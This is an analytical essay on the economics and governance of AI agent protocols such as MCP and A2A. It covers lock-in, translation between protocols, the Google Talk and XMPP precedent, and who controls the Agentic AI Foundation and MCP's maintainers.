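The sponsors' private benefit from the protocol itself is probably a head start. Stripe had a working payment token when the Agentic Commerce Protocol launched, while other processors had to build their own. Google's wallet, search engine and shopping listings fit its protocol from the first day. These advantages should shrink as competitors catch up, unless shops have settled on a default by then.

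A large shop can support several protocols instead of depending on one default. If it sells $10 million a year through agents, an extra protocol that increases those sales by 2% adds $200,000 in revenue, which should justify some programming. A shop that sells $20,000 through agents would gain only $400, so it wouldn't add the protocol itself. It will use whatever its shop software supports, so companies such as Shopify, which helped Google write UCP and also connects its merchants to ChatGPT, choose for small merchants.

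## Lock-in and whether translation can loosen it

A shop that lets its software supplier choose a checkout protocol may find in five years that a better one exists, but keep the old one anyway. This is called lock-in: users stay with a technology because switching would be too expensive or disruptive, especially if others don't switch too.

In a hypothetical market, 100 hotels and travel agencies exchange bookings through one protocol. Being able to reach the others is worth €5,000 to each firm. A new protocol would be worth €3,000 more to each, and switching costs €1,000. For another €1,000, a firm can buy a converter, software that translates between the two protocols and keeps 90% of the value of reaching the other firms.

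| | Better protocol | Switching | Lost network benefit | Converter | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms move together | +3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| One firm moves alone | +3 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| One firm moves alone with a converter | +3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

Every firm would gain 2 if they all moved, but the first to move would lose 3, so none does. With the converter, a firm gains 0.5 even if no others follow. A converter that kept only 80% of the network benefit would reduce that small gain to zero.

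Even without a converter, the firms don't all have to move on the same day. Once a share *f* has moved, a firm on the new protocol gets 2 + 5*f* and a firm on the old one gets 5(1 − *f*), so the remaining firms gain by moving when *f* is above 30%. Until *f* reaches 60%, though, the firms that have moved are worse off than they were before anyone moved.

### Do markets get stuck with worse standards?

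Economists disagree about how often this happens. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example, arguing that typists and employers stayed with the layout because everyone else used it, even though better ones existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed his evidence in 1990. According to Farrell and Simcoe, Liebowitz and Margolis also think markets will typically settle on the best available technology, as long as the benefits of switching exceed the costs.

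In the hotel example, the benefit of 3 exceeds the switching cost of 1, yet no firm moves without help. The new protocol's owner might pay firms to switch if it could charge for the protocol later. If firms look only at how many others have already moved, the owner would have to pay the first firm about 3, and each later one a little less, until 30 had moved. The payments would total about 45, compared with a combined gain of 200 once all 100 firms had switched. But nobody collects fees for the use of an open protocol such as A2A, so the money would have to come from a sponsor that expects to earn it back elsewhere, as Google might from its cloud services.

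QWERTY is only one case, so even a clear answer about it wouldn't show how common the problem is. A good test would need markets in which chance gave the early lead to a clearly better or clearly worse product, and Farrell and Simcoe say such natural experiments are hard to find. They add that a market might choose the right standard but adopt it at the wrong time. One study they cite suggests that if the wrong choice would be very harmful, a government may do best to prolong the contest so that everyone can learn more.

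### What holds users of agents in place

The most obvious tie is stored context: the conversations, files and preferences that help an agent serve a particular person. The AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025) describes a cycle in which more context improves results, better results lead to more use, and more use adds context. At the time, OpenAI gave outside developers no way to read a user's ChatGPT "memories", even with the user's consent. If the traveller to Lisbon changed hosts, she might have to explain again that she wants a quiet room and often arrives late.

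She would also have to grant permissions again. The hotel issued its access token to her old host, so the new host needs its own, as it does for her calendar and airline. This might take one person a few minutes per service, but a company might need another security review of each connection.

Developers are also tied to particular models, because they adjust their prompts and tool descriptions until a model behaves well. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) note that small variations in a prompt can affect an agent's behavior. They count every prompt template as part of the code that someone has to maintain, so changing models can break things that used to work.

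Certified integrations may be harder to replace than prompts. A tool maker whose plugin OpenAI has approved for ChatGPT would presumably need a new review to enter another company's catalogue, and it can't speed up the review by writing better code.

These ties mostly cost the same whether a user leaves alone or with everyone else. In the hotel example, they would raise the switching cost of 1 but leave the network loss of 5 unchanged. If the switching cost were 4, each firm would lose 1 even if all 100 moved together, and a converter that only preserved contact between the protocols wouldn't help. Staying may then be sensible, although a provider may have made leaving expensive on purpose.

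### What one protocol upgrade cost

A2A's move from version 0.3 to 1.0 in March 2026 gives some idea of how much work it takes to change the protocol itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists the changes. For example, an agent that used to report a task as `working` now reports `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, and the command `message/send` became `SendMessage`. A program that expects one form can't read the other, even though the changes look trivial. A server also has to treat a request without a version number as 0.3, and the Foundation says this detail and one other "cost people a day each".

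Molecule AI's *Running A2A v1.0 in Production* (2026) describes how the company migrated all its agents in April. It had to handle four breaking changes, edit six files and run eight test scenarios. That seems a modest amount of work, although the file count doesn't show how many hours it took.

Some developers also had to wait, because the official software kit for JavaScript didn't reach version 1.0 until 22 July, four months after the specification was final. Microsoft warned users of its Agent Framework that the upgrade would break existing client and server code.

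The kits ease the change with a compatibility mode that converts between the two versions. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* describes one for Java that has to handle renamed commands and different web paths. The testers in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, used the same code for the agent's own work in every scenario, which suggests that the upgrade mainly affects the messaging around it. Two A2A maintainers said at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, a developer conference, that the breaking changes were unavoidable but that firms could migrate gradually.

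This migration was about as easy as they get, because the same project wrote both versions, wanted everyone to move and supplied the converters. Even so, some adopters had not kept up. The 36 misplaced Agent Cards that APIs.io found were presumably at the address that A2A abandoned in July 2025. A firm that left A2A for a rival protocol could expect less help with the move.

### The argument that models can translate anything

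Marro and Torr, of the University of Oxford, think language models will make converters so cheap that closed systems lose much of their hold. Platforms stay closed, they say, because connecting systems is expensive and because a platform with many users keeps them more easily if they can't take their data and contacts elsewhere.

Models weaken the first reason because they can match the fields in one system to those in another and write the code that connects them. RestGPT, one of the systems Marro and Torr cite, reads the description of a web service and writes a program that calls it and converts the reply. Models also weaken the second reason, because an agent can click through a website as a human would when the owner offers no interface for software. A platform would then gain little from refusing to offer one. Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability".

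A common protocol would save much less money if AI models could write adapters cheaply. Connecting 20 agents to 500 tools takes 10,000 adapters without a common protocol and 520 with one. If a programmer charged €5,000 per adapter, the protocol would save €47.4 million. If a model could write each adapter for €5, the protocol would save €47,400, which is too little for most companies to fight over for long.

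If each tool changed twice a year, adapters would need updating and checking 20,000 times a year without a common protocol, compared with 1,000 times with one. A model can also do the updating, but an adapter that handles payments still needs testing.

Their main evidence that agents can use ordinary websites comes from WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. Models have improved quickly since then and may well have passed the human score. The trend is good evidence that agents are able to use websites, but weaker evidence that they will have access to them, because the test sites, unlike Amazon, don't try to keep agents out.

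Marro and Torr still want developers to support open protocols, including A2A and MCP, and to build adapters between them in case the field splits. They also suggest that website owners add plain-text explanations and labels for agents, which would be a light kind of standard. Cheap translation would probably matter most in the choice of message formats, where it would leave the sponsors of rival protocols with less to fight over.

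### Where translation stops

A platform can refuse to deal with a translator. Farrell and Simcoe describe a converter that Atari built to let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights based on an encryption chip in each new game. Today's platforms can forbid automated access in their terms of service, or use tools such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense.

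Marro and Torr reply that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a person can do on a computer. If so, a website can't block agents without also blocking customers, unless the agents identify themselves, for example by signing their requests.

Translation may also work in only one direction. Farrell and Simcoe explain that the party who benefits from a converter usually pays for it, and has no need to make it work both ways. A firm can therefore reach a rival's users while keeping its own users out of the rival's reach. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, accused Microsoft of this in May 2013. TechRadar's *Larry Page* quotes his complaint that Microsoft had connected its email service to Google's chat while "not doing the reverse".

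Even a welcome translator makes mistakes. Marro and Torr acknowledge that a model may invent a match between two fields or leave out an important one, and that nobody may notice. If a model gets each field in a 20-field booking right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it would get the whole booking right only 67% of the time. At 99.9% per field, it would get the whole booking right 98% of the time. Developers can reduce the risk by having the model write an adapter once, testing it and then reusing it, though the adapter may fail when either system changes. Ordinary converters can also be unreliable. Many engineers blame device drivers, which translate between a computer and a printer or keyboard, for more system failures than anything else.

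Security is a separate problem. A translator usually has access to two systems at once, so one successful prompt injection attack could expose both.

Finally, a translator can't convert data it never receives. The AI Disclosures Project points out that platforms may let outside developers read a user's posts and files, but rarely share the behavioural profile they use for their own recommendations. Meta, for example, personalises its chatbot with Facebook and Instagram history but doesn't offer that full profile to others. The traveller could copy whatever her old host shows her into a new one, perhaps with a browser agent's help, but not what the old host had inferred about her and never displayed.

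Access can also disappear. Reddit, Twitter and Meta have restricted or started charging for interfaces that outside developers relied on. A browser agent might still reach the public pages, but it would be slower and might break the terms of service.

Marro and Torr also accept that lock-in could move to the agents. Someone whose agent connects to everything may find it easy to change hotels or shops but hard to change agents. The company running the agent would then have more bargaining power over those services, in addition to the control that hosts already have over tools.

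### Google Talk and XMPP

Developers who worry about a large company joining an open protocol often cite Google Talk. Google launched it in 2005 using XMPP, an open protocol for instant messaging. XMPP allows federation, which means that people can write to each other even if different organisations run their accounts, as with email. Google connected Google Talk to outside XMPP servers in January 2006, which let XMPP's users reach anyone who chatted through Gmail.

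In *How to Kill a Decentralised Network (such as the Fediverse)*, Ploum (2023), an engineer who was active in the XMPP community, describes what followed. He recalls that Google ran its own closed software, didn't implement the whole protocol, and sometimes lost its connection to other servers for hours or days. Other developers held back new features that wouldn't work with Google Talk, because most of their users' contacts were on it.

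In May 2013, Google announced it was replacing Talk with Hangouts. EFF, the digital rights group, reported that Google was dropping the connection to other providers' servers. People could still log in to a Google account with other software, and Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013) found that such software could still exchange messages with Hangouts users. But contacts with accounts elsewhere would not appear as available, and Google gave its users no notice. It told the public that new technical demands had made the decision necessary. Page complained about Microsoft at the same conference, in a speech that *Why Larry Page's kumbaya moment sounded hollow* (Kopytoff, 2013) dates to 15 May.

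The separation took years. In *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk*, a post on the XMPP Standards Foundation's blog, fippo (2015) wrote that the old Google Talk servers still exchanged messages with some outside servers. Others, including jabber.org, had themselves refused to connect since May 2014, with good reason, because Google didn't use the encryption between servers that the XMPP standard had required since 2004. Hangouts users might see an outside contact as available but never receive that person's messages.

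Google's disconnection hurt people outside Google far more than its own users. If 95 out of every 100 people on a network have Google accounts and Google disconnects, its users lose 5% of their possible contacts and everyone else loses 95%. Ploum writes that even committed XMPP users like him had to open Google accounts to stay in touch with friends. In *Introducing Google Cloud Messaging XMPP Endpoint*, a message to a university networking list, Jesse (2013) expected that his organisation might have to maintain three chat services. He also saw a possible benefit, since Google had been "sucking the oxygen out of open standards development".

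Ploum argues that Google joined XMPP, slowed it down and then crippled it by leaving. He thinks XMPP would have grown more slowly without Google but might now be larger and healthier. He published this in June 2023, when Meta was preparing to connect its Threads app to ActivityPub, the open protocol behind the social network Mastodon. Some Mastodon server operators wanted to block Threads.

Gruber (2023), a technology writer, rejects the comparison. Classic instant messaging reached people only while they were logged in, and services that store messages replaced it. He therefore thinks XMPP would be irrelevant today whatever Google had done, though he grants that nobody can prove this. Rochko (2023), in *What to know about Threads*, argues that XMPP never really existed outside "nerd circles", so when Google left, it took away users XMPP had never attracted on its own. He argues that Mastodon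 already had its own users and a known name, and that if Threads left, Mastodon would be back where it was before Threads joined. Rochko founded Mastodon and welcomed Meta's decision, so he had an interest in the optimistic reading.

*Concealing for Freedom* reports a third explanation, from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. He argues that federated services stagnate because no one can update every server at once, while a centralised service can keep improving. Ploum's memory of delayed features also fits this explanation. Google may have been the worst case of a problem that any large server slow to update would have caused.

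User numbers would help to decide between these explanations. If XMPP had about as many active users outside Google in 2014 as in 2005, Rochko is probably right that Google's exit only removed what its arrival had added. A fall well below the 2005 level would support Ploum, unless other instant messaging services lost users just as fast, which would favor Gruber's explanation. None of the three gives these figures.

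MCP's position differs from XMPP's because several large companies use MCP. If one left, tool makers would still have other hosts to serve, but a tool maker that relied mostly on the departing host would need a second connection. A language model could probably write the code in an afternoon, but the host would decide whether to accept the connection.

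## Neutral foundations: what the claim of neutrality covers

XMPP already had a neutral body behind it, the XMPP Standards Foundation, when Google disconnected Hangouts from other providers. The foundation still controlled the protocol, but it had no say over Google's servers. MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also describes itself as neutral, so an adopter needs to know what that word covers. People use it for at least four different claims:

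- **Open use:** anyone may copy the text and code and build on them.
- **Shared control:** no single firm decides what changes.
- **Influence not for sale:** a firm gets no extra say by paying more or holding a reserved seat.
- **Even results:** the standard favours no party over another.

A standards body can let anyone use its standard and still produce one that favors some businesses over others. Suppose 50 hotels write a discovery standard. Each has one vote, nobody pays a fee, and anyone may use the standard. They agree that search services will rank hotels by number of past bookings. This puts the large chains above a new guesthouse in every list, although nobody paid for that result or broke a rule.

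A foundation's voting rules can't guarantee that a standard will benefit firms equally. Unless the winner compensates the loser, a standard favours no firm only if the firms started with a pure coordination problem, meaning they needed to agree on a standard but didn't care which one. A foundation can't create that condition through good governance.

The Agentic AI Foundation's own argument is mostly about shared control. When A2A joined in August 2026, the foundation noted that its supporters include direct competitors and argued that such a group holds together only "under governance that no single participant controls".

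According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, MCP's code and specification carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The licence also covers any patents that contributors hold on what they contributed, so they can't charge for those later. The project is legally part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company whose policies cover the use of the project's trademarks. Anthropic therefore no longer sets the terms on which competitors may use the name.

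### Who sits on the board

The foundation sells membership in tiers. These are the Agentic AI Foundation's list prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat, which all Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | None listed |
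| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no vote |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight joined at the launch, and the tier is now full. An executive from Shopify took the Gold seat in January 2026. In February the foundation named David Nalley, a director at Amazon Web Services, as chair of the board.

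The launch announcement listed 49 members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 146 in February, and later announcements gave 190 in May and 247 in August. By October there were 305. All members outside the founding eight share one board seat.

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a web standards mailing list that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied by citing the fees of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Eclipse Foundation, and said such fees mostly pay for staff.

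Carvalho's description is only partly right, because money alone no longer buys a seat. Influence on the board depends more on having joined at the start than on how much a member pays. A company that offered the $350,000 Platinum fee today would be turned away. By August the foundation had announced 43 Gold members. At list prices they would together pay $8.6 million, about three times the Platinum members' $2.8 million, but they have one seat to the Platinum members' eight.

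Other bodies linked to the Linux Foundation spread their board seats more widely. FINOS (2024), which hosts open-source projects for financial firms, lets Gold members elect one representative for every three members, up to five representatives. It gives Silver members one representative. Under that rule, the Agentic AI Foundation's Gold members would have five seats. The OpenInfra Foundation's board includes representatives of individual members, who don't have to work for a paying company.

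The board controls the budget, the strategy and the membership rules. It also appointed a technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. Each Platinum member has one person on the committee. Anthropic's representative is the chair and Microsoft's is the co-chair. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's application rules, a project needs the approval of a majority of this committee and then of the board. In September 2026 the foundation reported that both bodies had approved a new "Sandbox" phase, because the old rules excluded young projects by requiring wide use in production.

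The committee's power over admissions could matter a good deal, because a new rival to A2A would have to persuade it to get the foundation's backing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the companies that formed the A2A project, hold three of the committee's eight seats. They would be judging a competitor, though they might well vote to admit it.

### How the maintainers decided to drop Sampling

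The project's maintainers, rather than the board or the technical committee, write MCP. They do so under rules that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025, four months before the foundation existed.

The Sampling feature let a server use the host's model. On 14 April 2026, Kurtis Van Gent, one of the core maintainers who steer the specification, proposed phasing it out along with two other features, Roots and Logging. The header of the proposal, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), lists Van Gent as both author and sponsor. A sponsor is supposed to review a proposal, ask for changes and bring it to the core maintainers for a decision. The core maintainers approved it, and the change appeared in the specification of 28 July, 105 days after the proposal.

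Dropping Sampling reversed a recent decision. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals also contains "Sampling With Tools", a proposal to extend Sampling that dates from 30 September 2025 and was also approved. The proposal to drop Sampling came less than seven months later. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a summary of the new version, calls the loss of Sampling the heaviest of the three and the least visible in the list of changes.

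The maintainers may have been right to drop Sampling. They have also tightened the procedure since, so that a proposal normally needs a whole working group behind it. Suppose the owner of the flight database had built on Sampling and wanted it back. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the owner would have to:

1. Take the idea to the working group that covers the subject and win its agreement. A draft that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant.
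2. Build a working prototype.
3. Wait for the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, to accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. They consider its benefit to the whole ecosystem, the support it has, and how well it fits the project's roadmap and design principles.
4. If they accept it, write the final text and complete a reference implementation. Someone also has to supply a test that shows whether software follows the new rule.

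After a rejection, the owner could revise the proposal or write a competing one. There is nobody outside the project to appeal to.

Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, which then need a two-thirds vote of the core maintainers and approval from LF Projects. The governance page calls them "final decision makers" and uses the traditional open-source title for their role, "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

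Both MCP leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, four months after Anthropic donated MCP, and the same announcement made an Amazon engineer a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ordinary contributors can't work their way up to lead, because the path in *MCP Contributor Ladder* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2026) runs from first-time contributor only as far as core maintainer. The project drew up its rules for replacing a lead in a proposal dated 5 December 2025, four days before the donation.

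Anthropic formally has no seat. Maintainers hold their roles as individuals, indefinitely, and keep them if they change jobs. Anthropic could therefore lose a lead maintainer to a competitor, or gain a core maintainer by hiring one. Delimarsky came to Anthropic from Microsoft. The rule protects maintainers' independence only to the extent that they are willing to vote against their employers' interests.

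OpenAI and Amazon also employ core maintainers. Like Anthropic, both sell access to models, so all three could earn a little more without Sampling. Several competitors can therefore share control and still have a common interest that small tool makers lack, though this interest doesn't show why the maintainers dropped Sampling.

The eight seats on A2A's steering committee, by contrast, belong to companies. The foundation announced no change to that committee when A2A joined. Control is shared more widely in A2A than in MCP, since none of the eight companies can decide alone, but a hotel chain still has no vote.

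### The case that governance is closing

*Agentic AI*, the August 2026 study by Gamba and colleagues, is the most detailed criticism of these arrangements. Whether agents will bring "User Empowerment or Foreclosure", the question in the study's full title, depends on whether users keep some organised way to challenge the rules. Gamba and colleagues compare agents with ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

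Spam filtering is their clearest warning. In the early years, volunteers kept public lists of abusive senders. Anyone could see roughly how a sender got onto a list, and senders could argue to be removed. As spam grew into an industry, the large email providers replaced these lists with private classifiers trained on data that only they had. Inboxes improved a great deal, but users had less say in the filtering and small senders lost any way to challenge the criteria. The main industry forum on the subject restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

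Gamba and colleagues see an early version of this in MCP. They find that its institutional home, board and procedures were in place within about two years of its release. By contrast, the volunteers behind the main ad-blocking list had worked for five years before a company introduced a paid scheme for "acceptable" advertisements, and the public spam lists had existed for eight years before the industry forum began. With agents, the institutions came before any long period of community practice.

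They also criticise what the foundation can keep private. MCP publishes its technical decisions and the discussions behind them, but the foundation does not have to publish its budget or membership decisions. Users and public-interest groups have no formal standing, and nobody can contest a change to MCP on the grounds that it harms users. Other bodies have made firmer promises. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, says that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict, and the W3C's design principles put users ahead of the companies that build browsers.

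The study makes one important mistake when it says that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals to change MCP. Under MCP's rules the maintainers decide, and none of them holds a seat because a company paid for it. But this correction does little to support the foundation's claim of neutrality. The rules let two employees of one company appoint all the other maintainers, which is arguably more restrictive than charging a fee.

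The argument from speed is also weaker than it looks. Google released Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in June 2014 and announced its move to a foundation 13 months later. MCP's move also took just over a year, and Kubernetes turned out fairly well for Google's competitors. Rules written early may even be fairer if the parties don't yet know who will gain. The division of board seats hasn't changed since the study's cut-off and can fairly be called settled. Some of the foundation's rules have changed, including those on sponsors and new projects, so it is too early to call its procedures settled.

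Four chosen histories can't show how often this kind of closure happens. Gamba and colleagues don't claim it has happened to agents yet, and they describe the current choices as still open to challenge.

### The foundation's reply

Nalley (2026) makes the Agentic AI Foundation's case in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. Seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and commerce, take members from every tier. Platinum and Gold members chaired the groups when Nalley wrote, but under the current list of benefits, Silver members can chair them too. In a separate post about membership, the foundation says that when a member can see what agents need, it wants that member "holding the pen". Public-interest groups can also join. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, became a Silver member in February.

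Nalley's best example is MCP Apps, the extension for interactive interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together. Nalley writes that MCP's move to neutral governance made their collaboration possible, but the dates don't quite support this. The companies filed the proposal on 21 November 2025, 18 days before the foundation launched, and finished it in January. If they knew the donation was coming, it could still have helped, but they evidently could start work while Anthropic owned the protocol.

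A better defence is that the large members watch one another. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all depend on MCP and would resist any change that helped Anthropic at their expense. Their resistance would also protect small tool makers. If Anthropic tried to make MCP work better with Claude than with ChatGPT, for example, the maker of the flight database would have OpenAI on its side.

This protection does not help when the large members agree. Most of the companies on the board own hosts or sell models, and they could easily take the same side on a question that divides hosts from tool makers. The exceptions are Bloomberg, which sells financial data and so shares some interests with the flight database, and the Gold representative's company, Shopify, which serves merchants. A hotel that wanted a rule on how hosts choose between tools would need more allies than these two.

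### Three earlier gifts

Google has given away several projects under different terms, and the results give some idea of which terms matter.

AMP was a format for web pages that load quickly on phones. Google launched it in 2015 and for years required it of any publisher that wanted a place in the "Top Stories" box on mobile search. Critics objected that one company ran the project, so in 2018 Google replaced the project's single leader with a steering committee, and in 2019 AMP joined the OpenJS Foundation, another Linux Foundation body. The requirement stayed in place until Google dropped it in 2021, because it was a rule of Google Search, which the foundation didn't control. Publishers could have copied the code and improved it, but Google had no obligation to accept their version for Top Stories.

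Google did give up control of Kubernetes, but the handover took years. It gave the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose board includes seats for its highest-paying members. Kubernetes has a separate steering committee elected by contributors, and a rule limits how many seats one company's employees can hold. Google ran the systems that tested and distributed the software until 2018, when it provided $9 million in cloud credits so that the community could take them over. Amazon and Microsoft now sell Kubernetes services that compete with Google's.

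Google probably still got what it wanted from Kubernetes. It was well behind Amazon in cloud computing, and a common system made it easier for customers to move their software between clouds. Kubernetes offers open use and shared control, but it helped some companies more than others.

Istio, which manages traffic between programs, shows what happens when a sponsor holds back a project's trademark. Google started Istio with IBM and Lyft in 2017, and in 2020 it put the trademark into a new organisation it had set up. IBM objected publicly, saying the partners had agreed at the outset that the project would go to the CNCF. Anyone could use the code throughout, but companies that sold products based on Istio had reason to worry about using the name. Google changed course in 2022, and the CNCF accepted Istio that September.

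| | What the sponsor gave up | What it kept | Did control change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | Sole authority over the code | The search results that rewarded AMP pages | Not over what publishers cared about |
| Kubernetes | The name and, in time, the votes | Its own cloud service | Yes |
| Istio, 2020 to 2022 | Direct ownership of the trademark | A large part in choosing who would hold it | Only partly |
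| MCP | The name and legal ownership | Employees in both lead roles, and its own host | Over the name, but so far not over the final decision |

MCP's legal position resembles that of Kubernetes, but MCP's maintainers are not elected. MCP also resembles AMP in that the decisions that matter most to a tool maker, such as which tools a host shows and what the host charges, are made outside the protocol.

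### Who could leave with the code

An open licence gives everyone the same right to fork MCP, which means to copy it and develop the copy separately. This right is much more useful to some firms than to others. If the flight database's operator forked MCP to restore Sampling, no host would have a reason to support its version. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft forked MCP together, tool makers would have to follow, because those companies' hosts reach many of the tool makers' customers. In the earlier example of 100 hotels and travel agencies, the remaining firms gained by moving once 30% had moved. Two or three large hosts could probably bring that share with them on the first day.

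The other large companies' ability to fork the code limits how Anthropic can use its employees' veto. The employees could block a change those companies wanted, but if they did so often, or in a way that obviously served Anthropic, the companies could leave and develop the code under a new name. The split would be disruptive for everyone for a while. So Anthropic can probably win small disputes but would be unwise to force a large one. A small firm can't make the same threat to leave, so it depends on the large ones to object for it.

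### Why give a protocol away?

A sponsor that gives away its protocol can no longer charge for it or change it to favor its own products. The usual explanation for giving it away is that the sponsor couldn't have used that power anyway, because adopters would have expected it to try.

Suppose a tool maker has to spend €100,000 to build on a protocol and expects €150,000 of benefit from it. Once it has spent the money, the sponsor could change the terms and take nearly all of the benefit, and the tool maker would do better to put up with this than to write off the work. Let *p* be the probability that the tool maker assigns to such a change. Its expected gain, in thousands of euros, is

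(1 − *p*) × 150 − 100

which is positive only if *p* is below one third. If tool makers put *p* at 40%, they expect to lose €10,000 each and stay away. If the sponsor can bring *p* down to 10%, they expect to gain €35,000 each and join. Suppose the sponsor earns €20,000 from each tool maker that joins, perhaps because people use its models more. With 1,000 tool makers, a believable promise is worth €20 million to it.

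A sponsor's promise to keep the terms has to be hard to take back, because a sponsor that planned to change them would make the same promise. The donation binds Anthropic fairly well on the text and the name, since Anthropic can't withdraw the licence on published versions or reclaim the trademark whenever it likes. It binds Anthropic less on future versions, where Anthropic's employees have the last word, and not at all on the terms of Anthropic's own host.

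Adopters' public statements fit this explanation. In the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement, an Amazon vice-president said the move meant developers could "invest confidently" in MCP, and Cloudflare's technology chief said open protocols let people build "without the fear of vendor lock-in". The timing fits less well, because by December 2025 MCP already had OpenAI's support and more than 10,000 servers, so plenty of firms had joined without the promise. The promise may have mattered more for later adopters, such as banks connecting systems that are expensive to change, or for keeping large competitors from starting a fork.

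The donation makes sense whether the sponsors had a coordination problem or a bargaining problem, so we can't infer from it alone which one they had. If Anthropic had little private benefit at stake, it lost almost nothing by giving MCP away and removed a reason for others to hesitate. If it had a lot at stake, giving up control of the protocol was a side payment to competitors in return for their support, and Anthropic could expect to earn more from its models and its host than it gave up.

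Anthropic gave MCP away but kept both lead roles, and the veto that comes with them, among its own staff. It would have no need to do this if it didn't care how MCP develops, so the veto is some evidence that Anthropic expects disagreements it would like to win. An innocent explanation is that people who designed a system often understand it best. Many open-source projects have done well under their founders. Python's creator, for example, had the last word on the language until 2018, when its developers switched to an elected council.

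How the leads use their veto would help separate these explanations, and MCP's rules expect them to explain their reasoning in public. A veto on a clumsy or insecure design would fit the innocent explanation. Blocking a sound proposal that would have made it easier for tool makers to do without a particular host would be evidence of a bargain.

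## Governance options and what each changes in the bargain

MCP's lead maintainers have a veto only because the project's rules give them one, and those rules can change. Some standards bodies limit what a sponsor can charge if its proposal wins, or stop one group of members from outvoting the rest. Legislators can force a firm to give competitors access, and governments can take part in standards work themselves. These options affect different parts of the bargain, so one that would help a lot with checkout protocols may not help with discovery.

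### Royalty-free patents

A standards body can require its members to license any patent that a standard needs, for a "reasonable" fee or for free. Farrell and Simcoe expect such rules to reduce the winner's share *W* and probably to raise the loser's share *L*. This lowers the vested interest *v*, so sponsors have less reason to hold out.

Suppose the winner of a contest gets 2 and the loser gets 1, after the loser pays the winner 0.2 in licence fees. A royalty-free rule changes the shares to 1.8 and 1.2, which cuts *v* from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier example, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average wait falls from 2.3 years to just over one year, and the expected discounted quality rises from 0.53 to 0.59.

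Patent owners would object that nobody will pay for research if the results earn no fees. The model supports them only when *v* is small. In one of Farrell and Simcoe's examples, a few proposals are far better than the rest, and a lower value of a number *a* makes such proposals more common. Giving the winner one more euro, at a cost of *k* euros to the loser, then strengthens the incentive to develop good proposals only if

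*k* < (*a* + 2) / (*a*(*v* + 1)²)

If *a* is 1 and the fee comes entirely from the loser, so that *k* is also 1, fees encourage invention only when *v* is below about 0.73. Above that, inventors lose more from the extra delay than they gain from the fees.

Bluetooth shows that royalty-free terms can work. Every maker of certified Bluetooth products has to license its relevant patents to all the others for free, according to *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013). But Intel, IBM and Nokia were among Bluetooth's founders, so the patent terms may not explain much of its success.

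These rules fail if a firm hides a patent until others have built on the standard. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against several firms for doing this, and in one case Dell agreed to license its patents for free. The rules would also change little for MCP, whose licence already covers contributors' patents. Most of the private benefit from agent protocols seems to come from head starts and control of hosts, which patent terms don't affect.

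### Votes, removals and published accounts

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, doesn't let any one category of member, such as producers or users, hold a majority on a committee that sets standards by consensus. Balanced voting doesn't affect the private benefit *D*, but it changes who can block a proposal. If tool makers could block one that suited hosts, they could ask for something in return.

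Bucknall and colleagues compare the Agentic AI Foundation with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes. The cloud foundation gives up to three board seats to Gold members and up to three to Silver members. Two elected developers and the chairs of two committees also get seats, and one of those committees represents companies that use the software but don't sell it. If the Agentic AI Foundation adopted those rules and filled every seat, its board would have 18 seats and its eight Platinum members would lose their majority, although some of the other ten people might work for companies with the same interests.

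The founding members would probably object, and three of them (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can each veto amendments to the foundation's charter during its first three years.

Seats also don't help members who can't afford to use them. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium-sized or large company spends about $50,000 a year to take part in one standards body. A guesthouse won't spend that much, and the firms that will are likely to be those with the most at stake. A foundation could use large members' fees to cover small members' costs.

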